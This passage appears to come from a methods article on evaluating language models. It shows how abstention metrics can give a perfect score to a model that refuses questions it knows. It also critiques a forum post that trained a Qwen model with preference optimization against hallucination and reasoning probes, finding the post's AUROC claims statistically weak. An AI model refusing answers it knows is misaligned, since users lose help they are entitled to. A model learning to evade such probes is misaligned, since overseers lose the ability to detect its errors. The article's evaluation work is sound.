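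Suppose the starting model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. One trained model answers the same 60 and refuses the other 40, for a perfect reliability score of 100. Another has learned 10 more answers, so it answers 70 correctly and refuses 30. If the evaluation leaves out the new answers, this model also scores 100. If it counts them as wrong answers to unknown questions, the score falls to 88.9. Either way, learning the new answers does not raise the score, and a model that knew them but refused to give them would score 100.

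*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* also labels test questions by the initial model's answers, so it has the same difficulty. How much this matters depends on how many questions would be labeled differently after training.

Using old labels can also make forgetting look like over-refusal. Suppose model C learned no new answers, and all 150 questions it forgot are among those it refuses. It then has 160 refusals of known questions under the old labels, but only 10 under labels from the trained model. An evaluator using only the old labels would see a problem but could mistake its cause, while one using only the new labels would miss the forgetting.

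A developer can avoid both problems by forcing the starting model and the trained model to answer every test question and keeping both results. Each question then falls into one of four groups: known throughout, newly learned, lost, or unknown throughout. If the trained model refuses a newly learned question, it is over-refusing. Refusing a lost question is appropriate because the model no longer knows the answer, but the loss should still be counted as a failure of the training.

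### When a rising AUROC is close to chance

A 2026 forum post shows how easy it is to read too much into a fresh probe. It describes using direct preference optimization to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer answers that scored lower on two probes, one for hallucination and one for weak reasoning. Over 200 training steps, the original probes' AUROCs stayed at about 0.50 and 0.34, while the AUROC of fresh probes rose from 0.472 to 0.528. The post concludes that the model had learned something along a direction the original probes couldn't detect, but both fresh-probe values are close to chance, which is 0.5.

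The AUROC is within 0.03 of chance at both ends of that rise. The post doesn't state how many cases it used for the AUROC. With 100 cases per class, the standard error would be 0.041, and neither value would differ significantly from 0.5. The only sample size the post gives is 25 per task, for a separate, preliminary test of behavior, and 25 cases per class would give a standard error of 0.082. An AUROC of 0.528 would need about 850 cases per class to be two standard errors above chance.

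The strongest point in the post's favor is that the AUROC rose at all ten checkpoints. This would be very unlikely to happen by chance if the measurements were independent, but they weren't, because the post tested each checkpoint on the same examples and the model changed only a little between checkpoints. A small drift unrelated to correctness could therefore produce a smooth rise. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels would show how often such a rise appears without any real link to correctness.

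The post also reports that learning accelerated, with the AUROC rising 2.6 times as fast in the second half of training as in the first. But its own figures show a rise of 0.026 in the first 100 steps and 0.030 in the next 100, a ratio of about 1.15. Half of the later rise came at the final checkpoint.

There is also no evidence that training broke the original probes. They performed just as badly on this test before training, when one of them had an AUROC of 0.34, which means it tended to rank the cases the wrong way round. The results don't fit any row of the table of outcomes, because no probe had a working signal before training. The post's general advice to fit fresh probes after training is still sound.

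The paper also describes a software error. In the first analysis, the original probes gave exactly the same scores at all four checkpoints tested because the program had failed, without warning, to load the trained weights. Every measurement came from the starting model. Comparing the model's raw output scores with those of the starting model revealed the mistake, since the largest difference was exactly 0. After the correction, it was 0.654. A developer whose probe seems unaffected by training should make this comparison before concluding that the signal survived.
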